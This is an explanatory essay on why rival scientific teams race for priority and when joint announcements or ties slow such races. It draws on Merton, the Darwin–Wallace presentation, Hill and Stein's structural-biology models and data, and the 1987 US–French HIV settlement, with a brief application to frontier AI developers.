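# Joint Announcements and Simultaneous Publication by Rival Discoverers

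## Why do discoverers race, and what does it mean to announce together?

In science, priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Teams working on the same problem race for priority when the first to disclose its result gets more credit. Rivals sometimes agree to publish on the same day, or to present their results at the same event, so that neither side loses the credit. The Linnean Society of London heard Charles Darwin's and Alfred Russel Wallace's accounts of natural selection at a single meeting in 1858. The Human Genome Project and the company Celera announced their drafts of the human genome together in June 2000. ATLAS and CMS, two detector teams at the CERN physics laboratory, presented their evidence for the Higgs boson on the same day in July 2012.

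An agreement to announce together can settle who gets the credit, but it is much less clear that it changes how fast or how carefully the rivals work beforehand. The difference matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the worry about their race concerns speed and care far more than credit.

### Recognition as property

The standard explanation of why scientists race comes from a 1957 paper on priorities in scientific discovery by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Once a scientist publishes a finding, anyone may use it, teach it or build on it without permission or payment. Merton argued that recognition for the discovery is nearly all the scientist still owns. Science also prizes originality, which in practice means being first, so someone who independently reaches the same result a month later gets very little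 recognition despite having done the same work.

Merton (1963) returned to the subject in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, drawing on a large collection of letters, memoirs and biographies. The mathematician Niels Abel reportedly needed brandy when he learned that Carl Jacobi had anticipated him. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud took an interest in questions of priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that such questions merely bored him. Merton attributed this concern to scientists' need for recognition rather than to vanity. Scientists learn that their work was worth doing when competent peers recognize it, so a strong wish for recognition can go together with real devotion to the subject.

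Merton also traced three habits to the reward for being first: secrecy in the early stages of a project, premature publication to stake a claim, and violent disputes afterwards. He quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who complained in 1828 that the fear of a competitor drives men of science to work hastily and alone on problems that need deliberation and help from others. When James Watson's memoir of the search for the structure of DNA appeared, some readers thought the wish to "scoop" rivals (to publish the same result before them) was a product of modern mass science. *Behavior patterns of scientists* (Merton, 1968) treated that belief as a new myth.

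Most of this evidence comes from well-known quarrels between famous scientists. It shows that the motive is strong in many great scientists, but it is weaker evidence of how far the motive drives an ordinary laboratory. Merton does cite one survey of eminent American scientists, who named rivalry as their most frequent motive after curiosity. The anecdotes also don't show the size of the priority premium, the extra credit that the first team receives over the second, though later measurements indicate that the first team gets well short of all the credit.

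### Why rivals find the same thing

Merton thought the historical record showed that discoveries do not generally depend on one irreplaceable person. If they did, races would be rare. He called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples" and wrote that the history of science contains thousands of them. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. In Merton's view, a discovery becomes close to inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem, whether a social need or a development within science drew them to it.

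Merton also made a stronger claim, summarised by the historian John Hedley Brooke, that multiples are the rule and discoveries with a single author are the ones that need explaining. Usually, on this view, somebody else was working towards the same discovery and stopped on hearing the news. Part of his argument is that scientists would hardly worry about priority unless they thought a rival was close. This is suggestive, but scientists can misjudge how close their rivals are, and nobody can observe the discovery that a forestalled rival would have made.

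Merton himself qualified the claim of inevitability. Historians know who succeeded in a multiple but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem before its solution becomes likely. A funder who cuts "wasteful duplication" down to one team may therefore lose the discovery, at least for a time. Two independent results also tend to confirm each other, though Merton notes that people have occasionally made the same error independently, and they are harder for the field to overlook. A second team is therefore useful even when it comes second, and an arrangement between rivals preserves that benefit if it keeps both teams working separately to the end rather than persuading one to drop out.

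Merton and Barber picked 264 multiples for close study and asked how many had led to strenuous conflict over priority. Of the 36 cases from before 1700, 92% had. The share was 72% in the eighteenth century, 74% in the first half of the nineteenth and 59% in the second half, and it fell to 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton tentatively suggested that scientists in crowded fields had come to expect others to make the same discoveries. The 264 cases are not a random sample, so part of the fall could reflect which modern cases they happened to collect. Even if the fall is real, scientists might dispute priority less often while racing just as hard to be first.

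### Darwin and Wallace in 1858

Darwin had the idea of natural selection long before he published it. He wrote a sketch in 1842 and a longer essay in 1844, which the botanist Joseph Hooker read. In 1856 he began a large book on species. The geologist Charles Lyell had pressed him to publish. Friends of Darwin's *01-Jul-1858* suggests that Lyell may have done so because he feared somebody would scoop Darwin.

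In February 1858, while collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, Wallace worked out the same mechanism and posted an essay on it to Darwin. He asked Darwin to forward it to Lyell if it seemed novel and interesting enough. Linda Hall Library's *Charles Darwin* notes that Wallace's covering letter does not survive. Nothing suggests that he asked for the essay to be published.

Wallace's essay reached Darwin in June. Darwin told Lyell that it seemed hard to lose "my priority of many years standing", but also that his first thought had been that publishing now would be dishonourable. He was troubled that he would be publishing because he privately knew Wallace was working on the same theory. He asked Lyell to judge the matter as if he were Lord Chancellor, the head of the English judiciary. Lyell and Hooker thus became brokers, third parties who arrange the terms and timing between rivals.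 A broker ideally has the trust of both sides, but these two were Darwin's close friends, and Wallace had wanted Lyell to read his essay but had not asked him to arbitrate.

In their covering letter of 30 June, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, Hooker and Lyell wrote that Darwin had proposed to get Wallace's consent and publish his essay as soon as possible, and was strongly inclined to withhold his own work in Wallace's favour. They approved of publishing Wallace's essay only on condition that Darwin did not withhold his. Darwin then left the matter to them. His infant son had just died of scarlet fever, and he wrote to Hooker that he was "quite prostrated" and could do nothing, but he sent the papers.

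An accident supplied the occasion. The Linnean Society had put off its last meeting of the season after the death of a former president, Robert Brown, and it needed an extra session on 1 July to fill his seat on the council. The arrangement was hurried even by the standards of the time: the Society's ledger suggests that the papers arrived on the day of the meeting itself, according to a 2016 article, *Further details concerning the Darwin–Wallace presentation to the Linnean Society in 1858*. Neither author attended. The Linnean Society's own record gives the order of reading:

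1. the covering letter from Lyell and Hooker;
2. an extract from Darwin's essay of 1844;
3. an abstract of a letter that Darwin had written in 1857 to the American botanist Asa Gray;
4. Wallace's essay.

Hooker and Lyell justified this sequence as the order of the papers' dates. They got two of the dates wrong, placing Darwin's sketch in 1839, though the earliest known draft is from 1842, and the letter to Gray a month too late. Neither error changes the sequence, and the choice of rule mattered more. Darwin had the idea in 1838, about nineteen years before Wallace. But priority ordinarily goes to whoever publishes first, and neither man had published the theory. Wallace's paper was also more finished, since Darwin had not written either of his texts for print. Hooker and Lyell chose the rule that put their friend Darwin first, while their letter gave the two men equal standing, stating that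 both could fairly claim to be original thinkers on the subject.

The letter also claimed that both authors had "unreservedly" placed their papers in the brokers' hands. This was false for Wallace, because nobody had asked him. Post took about three months each way, so asking him would have meant waiting until around the turn of the year. Wallace later told the naturalist A. B. Meyer that the essay "was printed without my knowledge" and that he had no chance to correct the proofs. He wanted Meyer to make this public. According to Van Wyhe (2023), the familiar story about Wallace now includes the claims that he did not consent and that placing Darwin first robbed him of his priority.

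Wallace's first reaction was warmer than that story might suggest. In October 1858 he thanked Hooker and called himself a favoured party, because the usual practice was to give all the merit to the first discoverer and little or none to later independent ones. Wallace had expected to lose under this practice, which is close to Merton's account of scientific property. He also told his mother that the affair assured him the acquaintance of eminent men when he came home. His gratitude was no doubt sincere, but he expressed it after the event, so it does not amount to consent.

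None of this slowed anyone down. Both men already had the theory when Lyell and Hooker stepped in, and only Darwin knew there was anything to race for. The arrival of Wallace's essay made Darwin work faster. He set aside his very long book and published the shorter *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859.

### Three ways to announce together

Rivals can choose to coordinate only the timing of their announcements. Each team writes its own paper from its own data, and both observe an embargo, an agreement not to disclose their results before a set date. Back-to-back papers, which are separate articles by rival teams that a journal prints together by agreement, work this way, as did the ATLAS and CMS presentations. Readers can still compare the two results and decide that one team did the better job.

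In a merger, the teams pool their data and publish a single joint result, so neither comes second. They have to show each other their work before publication and agree on a method, and they lose the check that two separate results would have provided. Because they have to start cooperating before the race ends, a merger seems more likely than a shared date to change the work itself.

A tie is an agreement to say that the rivals finished together, whoever was ahead. A broker often declares the tie, as happened with the human genome in 2000. The two results may still differ in quality, method or completeness.

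Lyell and Hooker set a common date and declared something close to a tie, but they left the texts separate. Papers can share a date without anyone declaring a tie. If the Society had printed the same papers in the same issue without a covering letter, Darwin and Wallace would have shared a date, and readers would have had to work out the ranking themselves.

### What the race is for

Darwin and Wallace could compete only for credit, because nobody could patent natural selection and knowing about it a year early gave no one power over anyone else. In other races, discoverers also compete for profit or for possession of the capability a discovery provides, and a joint announcement affects these prizes quite differently.

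Credit is a judgement made by other people, so it is comparatively easy to divide. If colleagues, journals and prize committees accept that two teams made a discovery at the same time, it counts as simultaneous for most purposes.

Profit depends on patents, customers, contracts and investors, and a joint announcement does not by itself divide it. Each company keeps its own patents and still sells its own product. To divide the money, they would need a further agreement, such as a licence or a revenue split. Sharing credit may still reduce a company's profit, since investors and customers may pay extra for a reputation as the pioneer. But the loss could be small, and a company might be happy to share the credit while keeping its market.

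Of the three prizes, possession of the capability is the hardest to share by announcement, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's recognition. A government that builds the first atomic bomb has the bomb before its rival does, whatever the two later agree to tell the press. Frontier AI developers may be racing for all three prizes at once. Suppose two of them announced at the same time that they had reached the same capability milestone, a stated level of AI performance that brings prestige or commercial advantage to whoever reaches it first. If one had reached it four months earlier, it would still have had four more months to use the model, including to help build the next one.

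## Does sharing the credit equally slow a race?

A team that expects more credit for finishing first has a reason to stop work early and publish. If both teams expected equal credit, that reason ought to disappear. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein modeled this reasoning and tested parts of the model on structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In the model, scientists who expect equal credit from the outset slow down. An agreement to share credit made only at the finish, as in the case of Darwin and Wallace, comes too late to change how the rivals work.

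### How the split of credit sets the pace

Two equally able scientists work separately on the same project. Neither can see how far the other has got, and neither earns any credit before publishing. Each chooses her working time, m, to maximise

e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π·θ1 + (1 − π)·θ2]

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the time in years between starting the project and publishing it.
- r is the discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value as it moves further into the future.
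- P is the project's potential, meaning its value if somebody did it perfectly.
- Q(m) is quality, the fraction of that potential that the scientist achieves. It rises towards 1 as she works longer, but each extra month adds less than the one before.
- π is her probability of finishing first. It depends on her own working time, on her rival's, and on how likely it is that a rival has started at all.
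- θ1 and θ2 are the credit for the winner and the loser, as fractions of the value of each one's own paper. The gap between them, θ1 − θ2, is the priority premium.

The square bracket is the share of credit that she can expect. Another week of work improves the paper, but it also delays the reward and gives her rival a week in which to publish first. She stops when the gain no longer covers the two losses, which happens when

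Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + h·(θ1 − θ2) / [π·θ1 + (1 − π)·θ2]

Here Q′(m) is the rate at which quality is improving, and h is the rate at which her chance of winning falls as she works longer. The last term represents the pressure of the race.

If the winner and the loser get the same credit, θ, the bracket becomes π·θ + (1 − π)·θ = θ, so her chance of winning does not affect her decision. The pressure term is zero, and she follows the rule Q′(m)/Q(m) = r, as she would with no rival.

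When the credit is unequal, scientists spend less time on a project if the gap in credit is wider, if rivals tend to start closer together, or if a rival is more likely to exist. The project's importance, P, cancels out of the stopping rule, so it affects that time only indirectly. Hill and Stein add an earlier stage in which each scientist decides how much to invest in getting the project started, which in structural biology largely means trying to grow a usable crystal of the protein. More important projects attract more investment, so a rival is more likely to be working on them. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush most on the problems their field considers most important.

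### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative calculations, not estimates. Suppose quality follows Q = 1 − e^(−m) and the discount rate is 0.1 a year. A rival is certain to enter and is equally likely to start at any time from a year before the scientist to a year after her. The winner's and loser's shares of credit sum to 1.

The possible starting times span two years, so each extra year of work lowers the scientist's chance of winning by one half. Both rivals face the same choice and settle on the same working time, so each wins half the time and expects half the credit. The pressure term is then ½·(θ1 − θ2) divided by ½, or simply θ1 − θ2. With this quality curve, Q′/Q equals 1/(e^m − 1), and solving for m gives

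m = ln(1 + 1/(0.1 + θ1 − θ2))

| Winner's and loser's shares | Working time | Quality | Quality discounted for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 (winner takes all) | 0.65 years | 48% | 45% |
| 71/29 (the split scientists expect) | 1.07 years | 66% | 59% |
| 56/44 (the split measured from citations) | 1.71 years | 82% | 69% |
| 50/50 (a tie) | 2.40 years | 91% | 72% |

The two middle rows use survey answers and citation data from structural biology. The number of years in each row depends on the quality curve, so only the pattern is informative. Moving from the expected split to a tie more than doubles the working time and adds 25 points of quality. But 16 of those points come from moving to the measured split, which would require only that scientists learn how credit is actually divided. Moving from the measured split to a full tie adds eight months of working time and raises the discounted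 value of the work by about 4%.

### What the loser really gets

Hill and Stein (2025) measured how credit is split between rival teams in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. Journals require scientists to upload a structure to the archive before they publish a paper on it. The archive records the date but normally keeps the upload hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had uploaded the same or a very similar molecule before the first team's structure became public, so both teams had finished without seeing the other's result. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

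Hill and Stein found that scooped teams' papers received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winners' papers, which gives the loser 44% of the total. Economists' models of such races commonly assume that the loser gets nothing. Winning teams were slightly more likely to come from highly ranked universities, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimate. Much of the penalty came from editors' decisions about which papers to publish. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the gap was 16%, and it shrank to 4% after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal each paper appeared in.

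Citations to a single paper probably understate what a scientist loses by being scooped. Scooped scientists also received 20% fewer citations to their other work from the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. The split of credit also varies with the reputations of the two teams.

Even so, scientists seem to expect a much harsher penalty for losing a race. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a competitor beating them to publication, and 822 replied. On average, they expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, which is the 71/29 split in the table. They estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication, compared with 3% in the data. Only 9% of the people contacted took part, and those who worry most about being scooped may have been more likely to answer.

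The expected penalty affects behaviour more than the measured one, because a scientist decides when to stop before she knows how the credit will be divided. Better information about the penalty might therefore have some of the same effect as sharing credit equally, without any deal between rivals. *Race to the bottom*, a 2021 policy brief by the same two economists for SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, similarly suggests narrowing the gap in credit, whether real or perceived.

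There is less evidence on ties. Hill and Stein left out pairs of papers that a journal had printed together in one issue, along with any pair released less than two weeks apart, so the nearest substitute is close finishes. Papers released within about a month of each other showed no difference in citations, whereas the loser's penalty reached roughly 50% when the gap was eight months. Publishing on the same date may therefore be enough to equalise the credit. This comparison is weaker than the main one, though, because the losing team can partly choose how soon to publish afterwards.

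### Whether racing makes the work worse

Unequal credit harms quality only if people respond by cutting their work short. Structural biology is a good field for testing this because it has objective scores of how precise a structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index for 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

Because the data do not show how crowded a project looked to the scientist at the time, the study predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts known beforehand such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. It compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them about two and a half months faster, and the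 structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The time estimate covers only the period between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the structure, so it excludes any rushing while growing the crystal.

The quality gap also appeared between projects by the same principal investigator, which suggests that it isn't just a result of careless scientists choosing prominent topics. Another alternative to racing, that important proteins are more difficult to solve, is harder to rule out. Adjusting for molecular size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, but size is not the only source of difficulty.

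Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to fill in the catalogue of known structures. These groups have less reason to care about priority, since only 19% of their structures in the sample led to a published paper, against 83% for other laboratories. Both produced work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, but ordinary laboratories fell further behind as the proteins became more promising. Quality also fell somewhat among the structural-genomics groups, perhaps because promising proteins really are harder. After subtracting that decline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened working time by more than four months and lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

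I find this the most persuasive part of the evidence, but it has two limits.

The subtraction is valid only if hidden difficulties affect both kinds of team equally. The structural-genomics groups also have larger teams and rarely write papers, and such differences could matter more on promising proteins. But these groups may also race a little, which would make the estimate too low, so Hill and Stein regard 0.4 as conservative.

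A randomised survey of 309 structural biologists avoids the problem of difficulty. Some read that a rival was unlikely to be working on their imaginary project, and others that a rival almost certainly was. The first group expected to take 17 months to finish and the second 11. The second group also planned fewer checks, but its score for care was only 3.4% lower. These are stated intentions, and people may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

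Later uploads recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to rushing, but the best version of a structure took 4.1 years to appear on average. Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that the field has spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repeats since 1971, at $120,000 a structure. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the original. Even the lower figure assumes that racing caused all the repeats it includes, though scientists would presumably have redone some of them anyway as equipment improved.

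### What equal credit would cost

Under a tie, each scientist in the worked example does better work and still expects half the credit. Her expected payoff is about a fifth higher than under the split that scientists expect now, which could draw more teams into the project. If the credit were exactly equal, the new teams would not make anyone hurry, but they would duplicate the expense of getting started. Some of that duplication would still be useful, for the reasons Merton gave. If the credit were only closer to equal, the extra competition would shorten working times again and undo part of the benefit.

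The larger drawback is delay. In the example, a tie makes each team take 16 months longer than it would under the expected split. The delay is worthwhile if society, like the scientists, discounts the future at 10% a year. But if the result is urgent, as with a treatment during an epidemic, and society's discount rate is 1, a year's delay destroys nearly two-thirds of the value. The best working time is then 0.69 years (ln 2), almost exactly what a winner-takes-all race produces. Hill and Stein do not recommend less competition in general, partly because racing also encourages effort and prompt disclosure.

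The results may not carry over to every field either. The model assumes that steady work produces better results, which fits refining a protein structure better than waiting for a lucky idea. It also assumes that researchers agree on which problems are promising and so crowd into the same ones. When Hill and Stein asked researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to condensed-matter physics, their survey questions, the threat of a rival shortened planned working times in all nine and reduced planned checks in most. But a project's importance raised expected competition much more in structural biology than elsewhere, so important work in other fields may suffer less.

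Credit is also the only prize in the model. Where the winner also gains profit or a useful capability, θ1 and θ2 must include those, and sharing the credit closes only part of the gap. If half the total prize is credit, split 71/29, and the other half goes entirely to the winner, the formula gives a working time of 0.80 years. Dividing the credit equally raises it to 0.98 years, a gain of about two months, compared with 16 months when credit is the whole prize.

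### Early and late agreements

The split of credit that a scientist expects affects her work only until she finishes it. Once both teams have finished, m and Q are fixed. Agreeing to share the credit equally at that point may spare them a quarrel, but it won't lead anyone to repeat an experiment or add a check. If the teams agree halfway through, the agreement can change only the remaining half of the work.

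Sharing credit at the end of a race can affect the earlier work if the scientists expect it. In a field where rivals customarily share credit, a scientist would expect less difference in credit between finishing first and second from the start, even if she had never spoken to her rival. A journal's standing promise to consider scooped papers could have the same effect. An unexpected one-off deal cannot affect the work done before it, although it may influence later races if others take it as a precedent.

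Even a well-known custom may do little to slow a race if it covers only close finishes. Suppose that, in the winner-takes-all case from the worked example, rivals who finish within a month of each other now split the credit equally. An extra week of work could turn a scientist's win into a tie, losing her half the credit, or a tie into a loss, losing her the other half. Each of these risks is as likely as the old risk of turning a win into a loss, so her expected loss of credit is unchanged and her working time stays at 0.65 years. The expected loss is exactly the same only because the example makes all starting times equally likely. If close finishes were more common than distant ones, the custom would slow the race somewhat.

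Removing the pressure completely would require an early promise of equal credit, even for a rival who finished many months behind. Such a promise is hard to make in a secretive field, where most losing teams learn of their competitor only near the end. It also invites copying, since a second team cannot easily prove it would have succeeded without seeing the first team's paper, an argument Hill and Stein cite from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David. The promise therefore needs some way to show that each team did its own work, such as the archive's dated and hidden uploads. Credit must also still depend on the quality of each team's result, as it does in the model. Otherwise, neither team would have much reason to use the extra time well.

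In the early years of structural biology, scientists who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others usually left them alone to solve the structure. This custom gave the first team time by ending the race rather than by sharing the credit. In the model, it leads to the ideal working time because the only uncertainty is in getting started, and a second team adds nothing after that. According to Hill and Stein, the custom became too difficult to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

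## Why would the team in front agree to a tie?

The team that expects to win gives up the most by promising to share the credit equally, and it is free to refuse. But it can still gain from a tie, because the agreement protects its share of the credit if a rival unexpectedly finishes first. Two matching results may also earn more credit together than one would alone, because each confirms the other.

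Let p be the leading team's chance of finishing first if the rivals make no deal, and let b be the extra credit that the matching results earn. As before, θ1 and θ2 are the winner's and loser's shares of the credit. Each team in a tie gets half of the enlarged total, so the leader accepts when

0.5(1 + b) ≥ p·θ1 + (1 − p)·θ2

The right-hand side is the credit that the leader can expect if it races on. When the two shares sum to 1, the condition becomes

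p ≤ ½ + b / [2(θ1 − θ2)]

If b is zero, no team with a better than even chance of finishing first will agree to a tie. The table below is illustrative and assumes a 10% bonus.

| Winner's and loser's shares | Highest p at which the leader accepts, if b = 0.1 | Bonus needed to persuade a leader certain to win |
|---|---|---|
| 56/44 (measured from citations) | 0.92 | 12% |
| 71/29 (what scientists expect) | 0.62 | 42% |
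| 100/0 (winner takes all) | 0.55 | 100% |

Leaders are therefore most willing to agree to a tie when it would do least to slow the race. With a 56/44 split, almost any leader will agree, but the premium for winning is so small that scientists have little reason to rush in the first place. In a winner-takes-all field, an early agreement to tie would slow the race most, but a leader with a 60% chance of winning will refuse. In the middle row, a leader with a 75% chance of winning should accept on the measured split, but will refuse if it expects the harsher one.

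### Reputation and the split

Hill and Stein also compared races between laboratories of different standing, judged by the citations each one's record would predict. When the two were evenly matched, the winner got about 55% of the citations. A well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one got 65%, but an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. The structures differed little in precision or in fit to the data, so better work does not obviously explain the gap.

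The well-known laboratory gets 65% if it wins and 54% if it loses. An equal split with a 10% bonus would give it 55%, only one point more than losing, so it accepts only if its chance of winning is below about 9%. The unknown laboratory gets at most 46%, so it should accept an equal split even if it is certain to finish first.

This assumes that readers will respect the tie. If the teams share only a date, readers may still favour the famous name. The well-known laboratory would then get about 60% of the citations (the midpoint between 65 and 54), and the bonus would lift that slightly above what it could expect from winning outright. It should accept a common date at any p. The unknown laboratory should also accept, unless its chance of winning is above about 87%. A famous leader therefore has good reason to prefer publishing side by side to a declaration that the teams are equals.

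### What can bring a leader round

Many leading teams do not know that they are ahead. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists rarely or never circulated their findings before journal publication. A team that knows nothing about its rival should put its chance of winning, p, near one half, and any positive bonus then makes a tie worthwhile. But a team that knows it is far ahead has little reason to propose a tie, so the other side may read the offer as a sign of weakness. Overconfidence can also prevent a tie. If each team in a winner-takes-all race puts its own chance at 60%, both refuse.

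A broker can help with the first problem by hearing from each team in confidence and suggesting terms without revealing who is ahead. Ari Patrinos of the US Department of Energy acted as broker between the genome rivals in 2000.

The size of b depends on the field and the claim. Hill and Stein suggest that a second result may attract more attention in an experimental subject, where replication itself has value, than in pure mathematics. A leader also has more to gain from a matching result if the finding is surprising, and colleagues are likely to doubt it, than if everybody expected it.

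A leader can also recover what it gives up in a tie if the same rival agrees to tie in later races. Suppose a sole win is worth 1, a tie is worth 0.55 to each team, and a loss is worth nothing. A leader certain to win gives up 0.45 by accepting a tie. If the later races have even odds, it gains an average of 0.05 by tying in each, so it needs nine of them to break even. A leader with a 56% chance of winning gives up only 0.01 on average, and a single later tie more than makes up for that.

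Funders can put more direct pressure on the leading team. A funder that wants the result accepted, or a quarrel ended, may care little about which team comes first, and it can threaten to cut the funding of a team that refuses a tie.

The teams need not split the reward evenly. Because matching results enlarge the total, teams that agree about their odds of winning can always find a division that leaves both better off. A team certain to win a winner-takes-all race would want at least 91% of the enlarged total. Rivals can write such a figure into a royalty contract, but they cannot tell their colleagues how to divide admiration, so they have to rely on crude signals such as the order of names or speakers. Lyell and Hooker used order as a signal when they put Darwin's papers before Wallace's.

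Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, gives a reason for an uneven split where a contract can enforce one. In his model, researchers put effort into an idea that may never work, and agree beforehand how much the discoverer and the others will receive. They leave the work to each other and give up too early if the others receive too much, but keep working on a failing idea, for fear that someone else will succeed, if the others receive too little. Equal sharing and winner-takes-all are therefore both inefficient, and the best contract leaves the others about as well off as if they had stuck to their ordinary work.

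### How the bargain can fail

Until both results are out, either team can break the agreement by publishing early. If a head start of one day counts as winning, a team that does this gains 0.45 in a winner-takes-all field but only 0.01 with a 56/44 split, so ties are hardest to keep where they are hardest to agree on. Fields differ on whether a day counts. The French scientist François Arago held that priority could depend on minutes, whereas structural biologists who publish within a month of each other are cited equally. When rivals agree early, a worse betrayal is possible, in which one team slows down to do more careful work and the other uses the time to finish alone.

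A leak can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Once reporters have one team's result, that team gets the public credit, and the other must either rush to publish or look like a follower. The other team may also suspect that the leak was deliberate.

A deal between two teams doesn't bind a third, which may publish before both of them if the leader has to wait for its partner. Structural biologists expected a 27% risk of this, but Hill and Stein found a rate of 8% in the most comparable real projects. Suppose the leader would then receive the loser's share, 44%. With a 10% bonus, an 8% risk lowers the highest p at which the leader accepts from 0.92 to 0.84, and a 27% risk lowers it to 0.67, so overestimating the risk again makes a deal harder to reach.

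### Giving up a lead in stages

A leading team can publish intermediate results as it goes instead of waiting for a tie at the end. It gets credit for them, but publishing lets its rivals catch up. The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that scientists face a prisoner's dilemma in which all would benefit if everyone shared but each does better by keeping quiet, so sharing needs something like a social contract. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replies that the wish for credit is by itself often sufficient reason to share.

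In a simple case, two equally able teams work on two equally hard stages, worth R1 and R2 in credit. One team has finished the first stage, and its rival, which shares all its results, is still working on it. If the leader publishes, it collects R1 and has an even chance of R2, for an expected total of R1 + R2/2. If it keeps quiet, it has an even chance of finishing the second stage before its rival finishes the first, and so collecting R1 + R2. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage, and the leader is left with an even chance of R2. The expected credit from keeping quiet is therefore R1/2 + 3R2/4, which is more than the credit from publishing only if R2 is more than twice R1.

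Heesen extends the result to any number of scientists and stages. If each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, or if earlier stages earn relatively more, immediate sharing is the only equilibrium, the only pattern in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In one of his examples, a scientist who works three times as fast as her rival expects 24 of the 32 units of credit if both share, and 23.25 if only she withholds. In another, the second stage takes a third as long as the first but earns the same credit, and both scientists withhold. Heesen accepts that real fields may not meet his condition, since whoever completes the last stage sometimes gets an outsized share of the credit.

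*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) shows that the credit for each stage need not be exactly proportional to the expected work. When stages follow one another in sequence, sharing remains an equilibrium if an early stage earns, per expected month of work, at least a fraction α of what a later stage earns. When some teams are faster than others at everything, α is the strongest team's share of the total ability, because that team has the most to gain from secrecy.

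Banerjee and colleagues also ask when a group of teams would do better by sharing only among themselves. This is the closest formal counterpart to a side deal between two leaders. Suppose three teams have 50%, 30% and 20% of the total ability. Early stages must earn credit at 50% or more of the later rate to keep the strongest team sharing openly when it acts alone, and at 80% or more to prevent a private pact that would benefit the top two. But if some teams publicly commit to openness in advance, and together they are at least as able as any single team, proportional credit makes open sharing the only equilibrium. Banerjee and colleagues compare this to the Polymath project, in which a core group of mathematicians first committed to working in public and others then joined.

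These models assume that the first to publish a stage gets all the credit for it, that the total credit is fixed, and that someone always completes the project. A matching result therefore earns nothing, and b is zero by construction. The models also treat each stage as either solved or unsolved, so no team can rush one and do it badly. They explain when a leader will give away knowledge, but not when it will share the credit for a finished discovery. In Strevens's model, the project can fail, so sharing raises everyone's chance of getting some credit. Heesen concedes that this is arguably more realistic.

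Teams in the models of Heesen and of Banerjee and colleagues also cannot leave the race. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), entering a race takes time and money, and scientists can stay out. Some who would have stayed to the end for a single large prize may drop out once others have published the easy stages, so sharing can delay the final solution.

### The HIV settlement of 1987

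Governments divided the credit for discovering HIV after the race was over. Luc Montagnier's group at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and Robert Gallo's at the US National Cancer Institute had both claimed the discovery, and both institutions wanted the patent on a blood test for the virus. Pasteur applied in September 1983 and the US government in April 1984, but the Americans received a patent first, in May 1985. Pasteur sued that December. It alleged that Gallo's group had used material Pasteur had supplied for research only, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., France Settle AIDS Test Dispute*.

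President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Jacques Chirac announced a settlement at the White House on 31 March 1987. The Cancer Letter (1987) reported the main terms:

- The two sides would own both sets of patents jointly.
- Each would pay 80% of its royalties towards a new AIDS research foundation, with three trustees from each side and at least four votes needed for any grant.
- Both would drop their legal claims, and neither would accept blame.
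- Both would endorse a seven-page chronology of the research, which thanked the vaccine pioneer Jonas Salk for his help.

Montagnier and Gallo also agreed to call themselves co-discoverers, according to *The Settlement (And Thereafter)*, part of a congressional subcommittee staff report sharply critical of Gallo. Robert Windom, then assistant secretary of health, told the subcommittee's staff that Reagan had personally ordered officials to seek a settlement. Windom thought the French were getting more than they deserved, but he conceded that the case was "gray, not black and white". A federal appeals court had revived Pasteur's lawsuit that same month. So the American side, which held the patent, had been ordered to seek a settlement and had some doubt that it would win.

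The two sides could easily divide the money and later change the split. Reagan had described the 80% as a contribution to the foundation, but the foundation kept only a quarter of the pool, and the two governments' institutions took 37.5% each. By 1994 the United States had received $20 million and Pasteur $14 million. The two sides then raised Pasteur's share of the pool to 50% and cut the American share to 25%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Admits French Role in HIV Test Kit* (1994).

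The agreed history did not last as well. A week after the signing, Gerald Myers, who ran a database of HIV genetic sequences at Los Alamos, wrote to government scientists that the American virus was very unlikely to be independent of the French one. Gallo later conceded that he had probably used a virus from Montagnier's laboratory, though investigators cleared him of stealing it. In 1994, the US government acknowledged the use of the French virus. In 2002, according to BBC Science Focus' *Who really discovered HIV?*, the two men publicly agreed instead that Montagnier's team had discovered the virus and Gallo had first shown its role in AIDS.

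The 1987 agreement could not bind a prize committee. In 2008 the Nobel Prize went to Montagnier and his colleague Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, and Gallo's exclusion outraged his many supporters, as Cohen (2016) recalls in *At gathering of HIV/AIDS pioneers, raw memories mix with current conflicts*. The committee honoured the discovery of the virus, so its choice fits the 2002 division of credit better than the equal split the governments had arranged.

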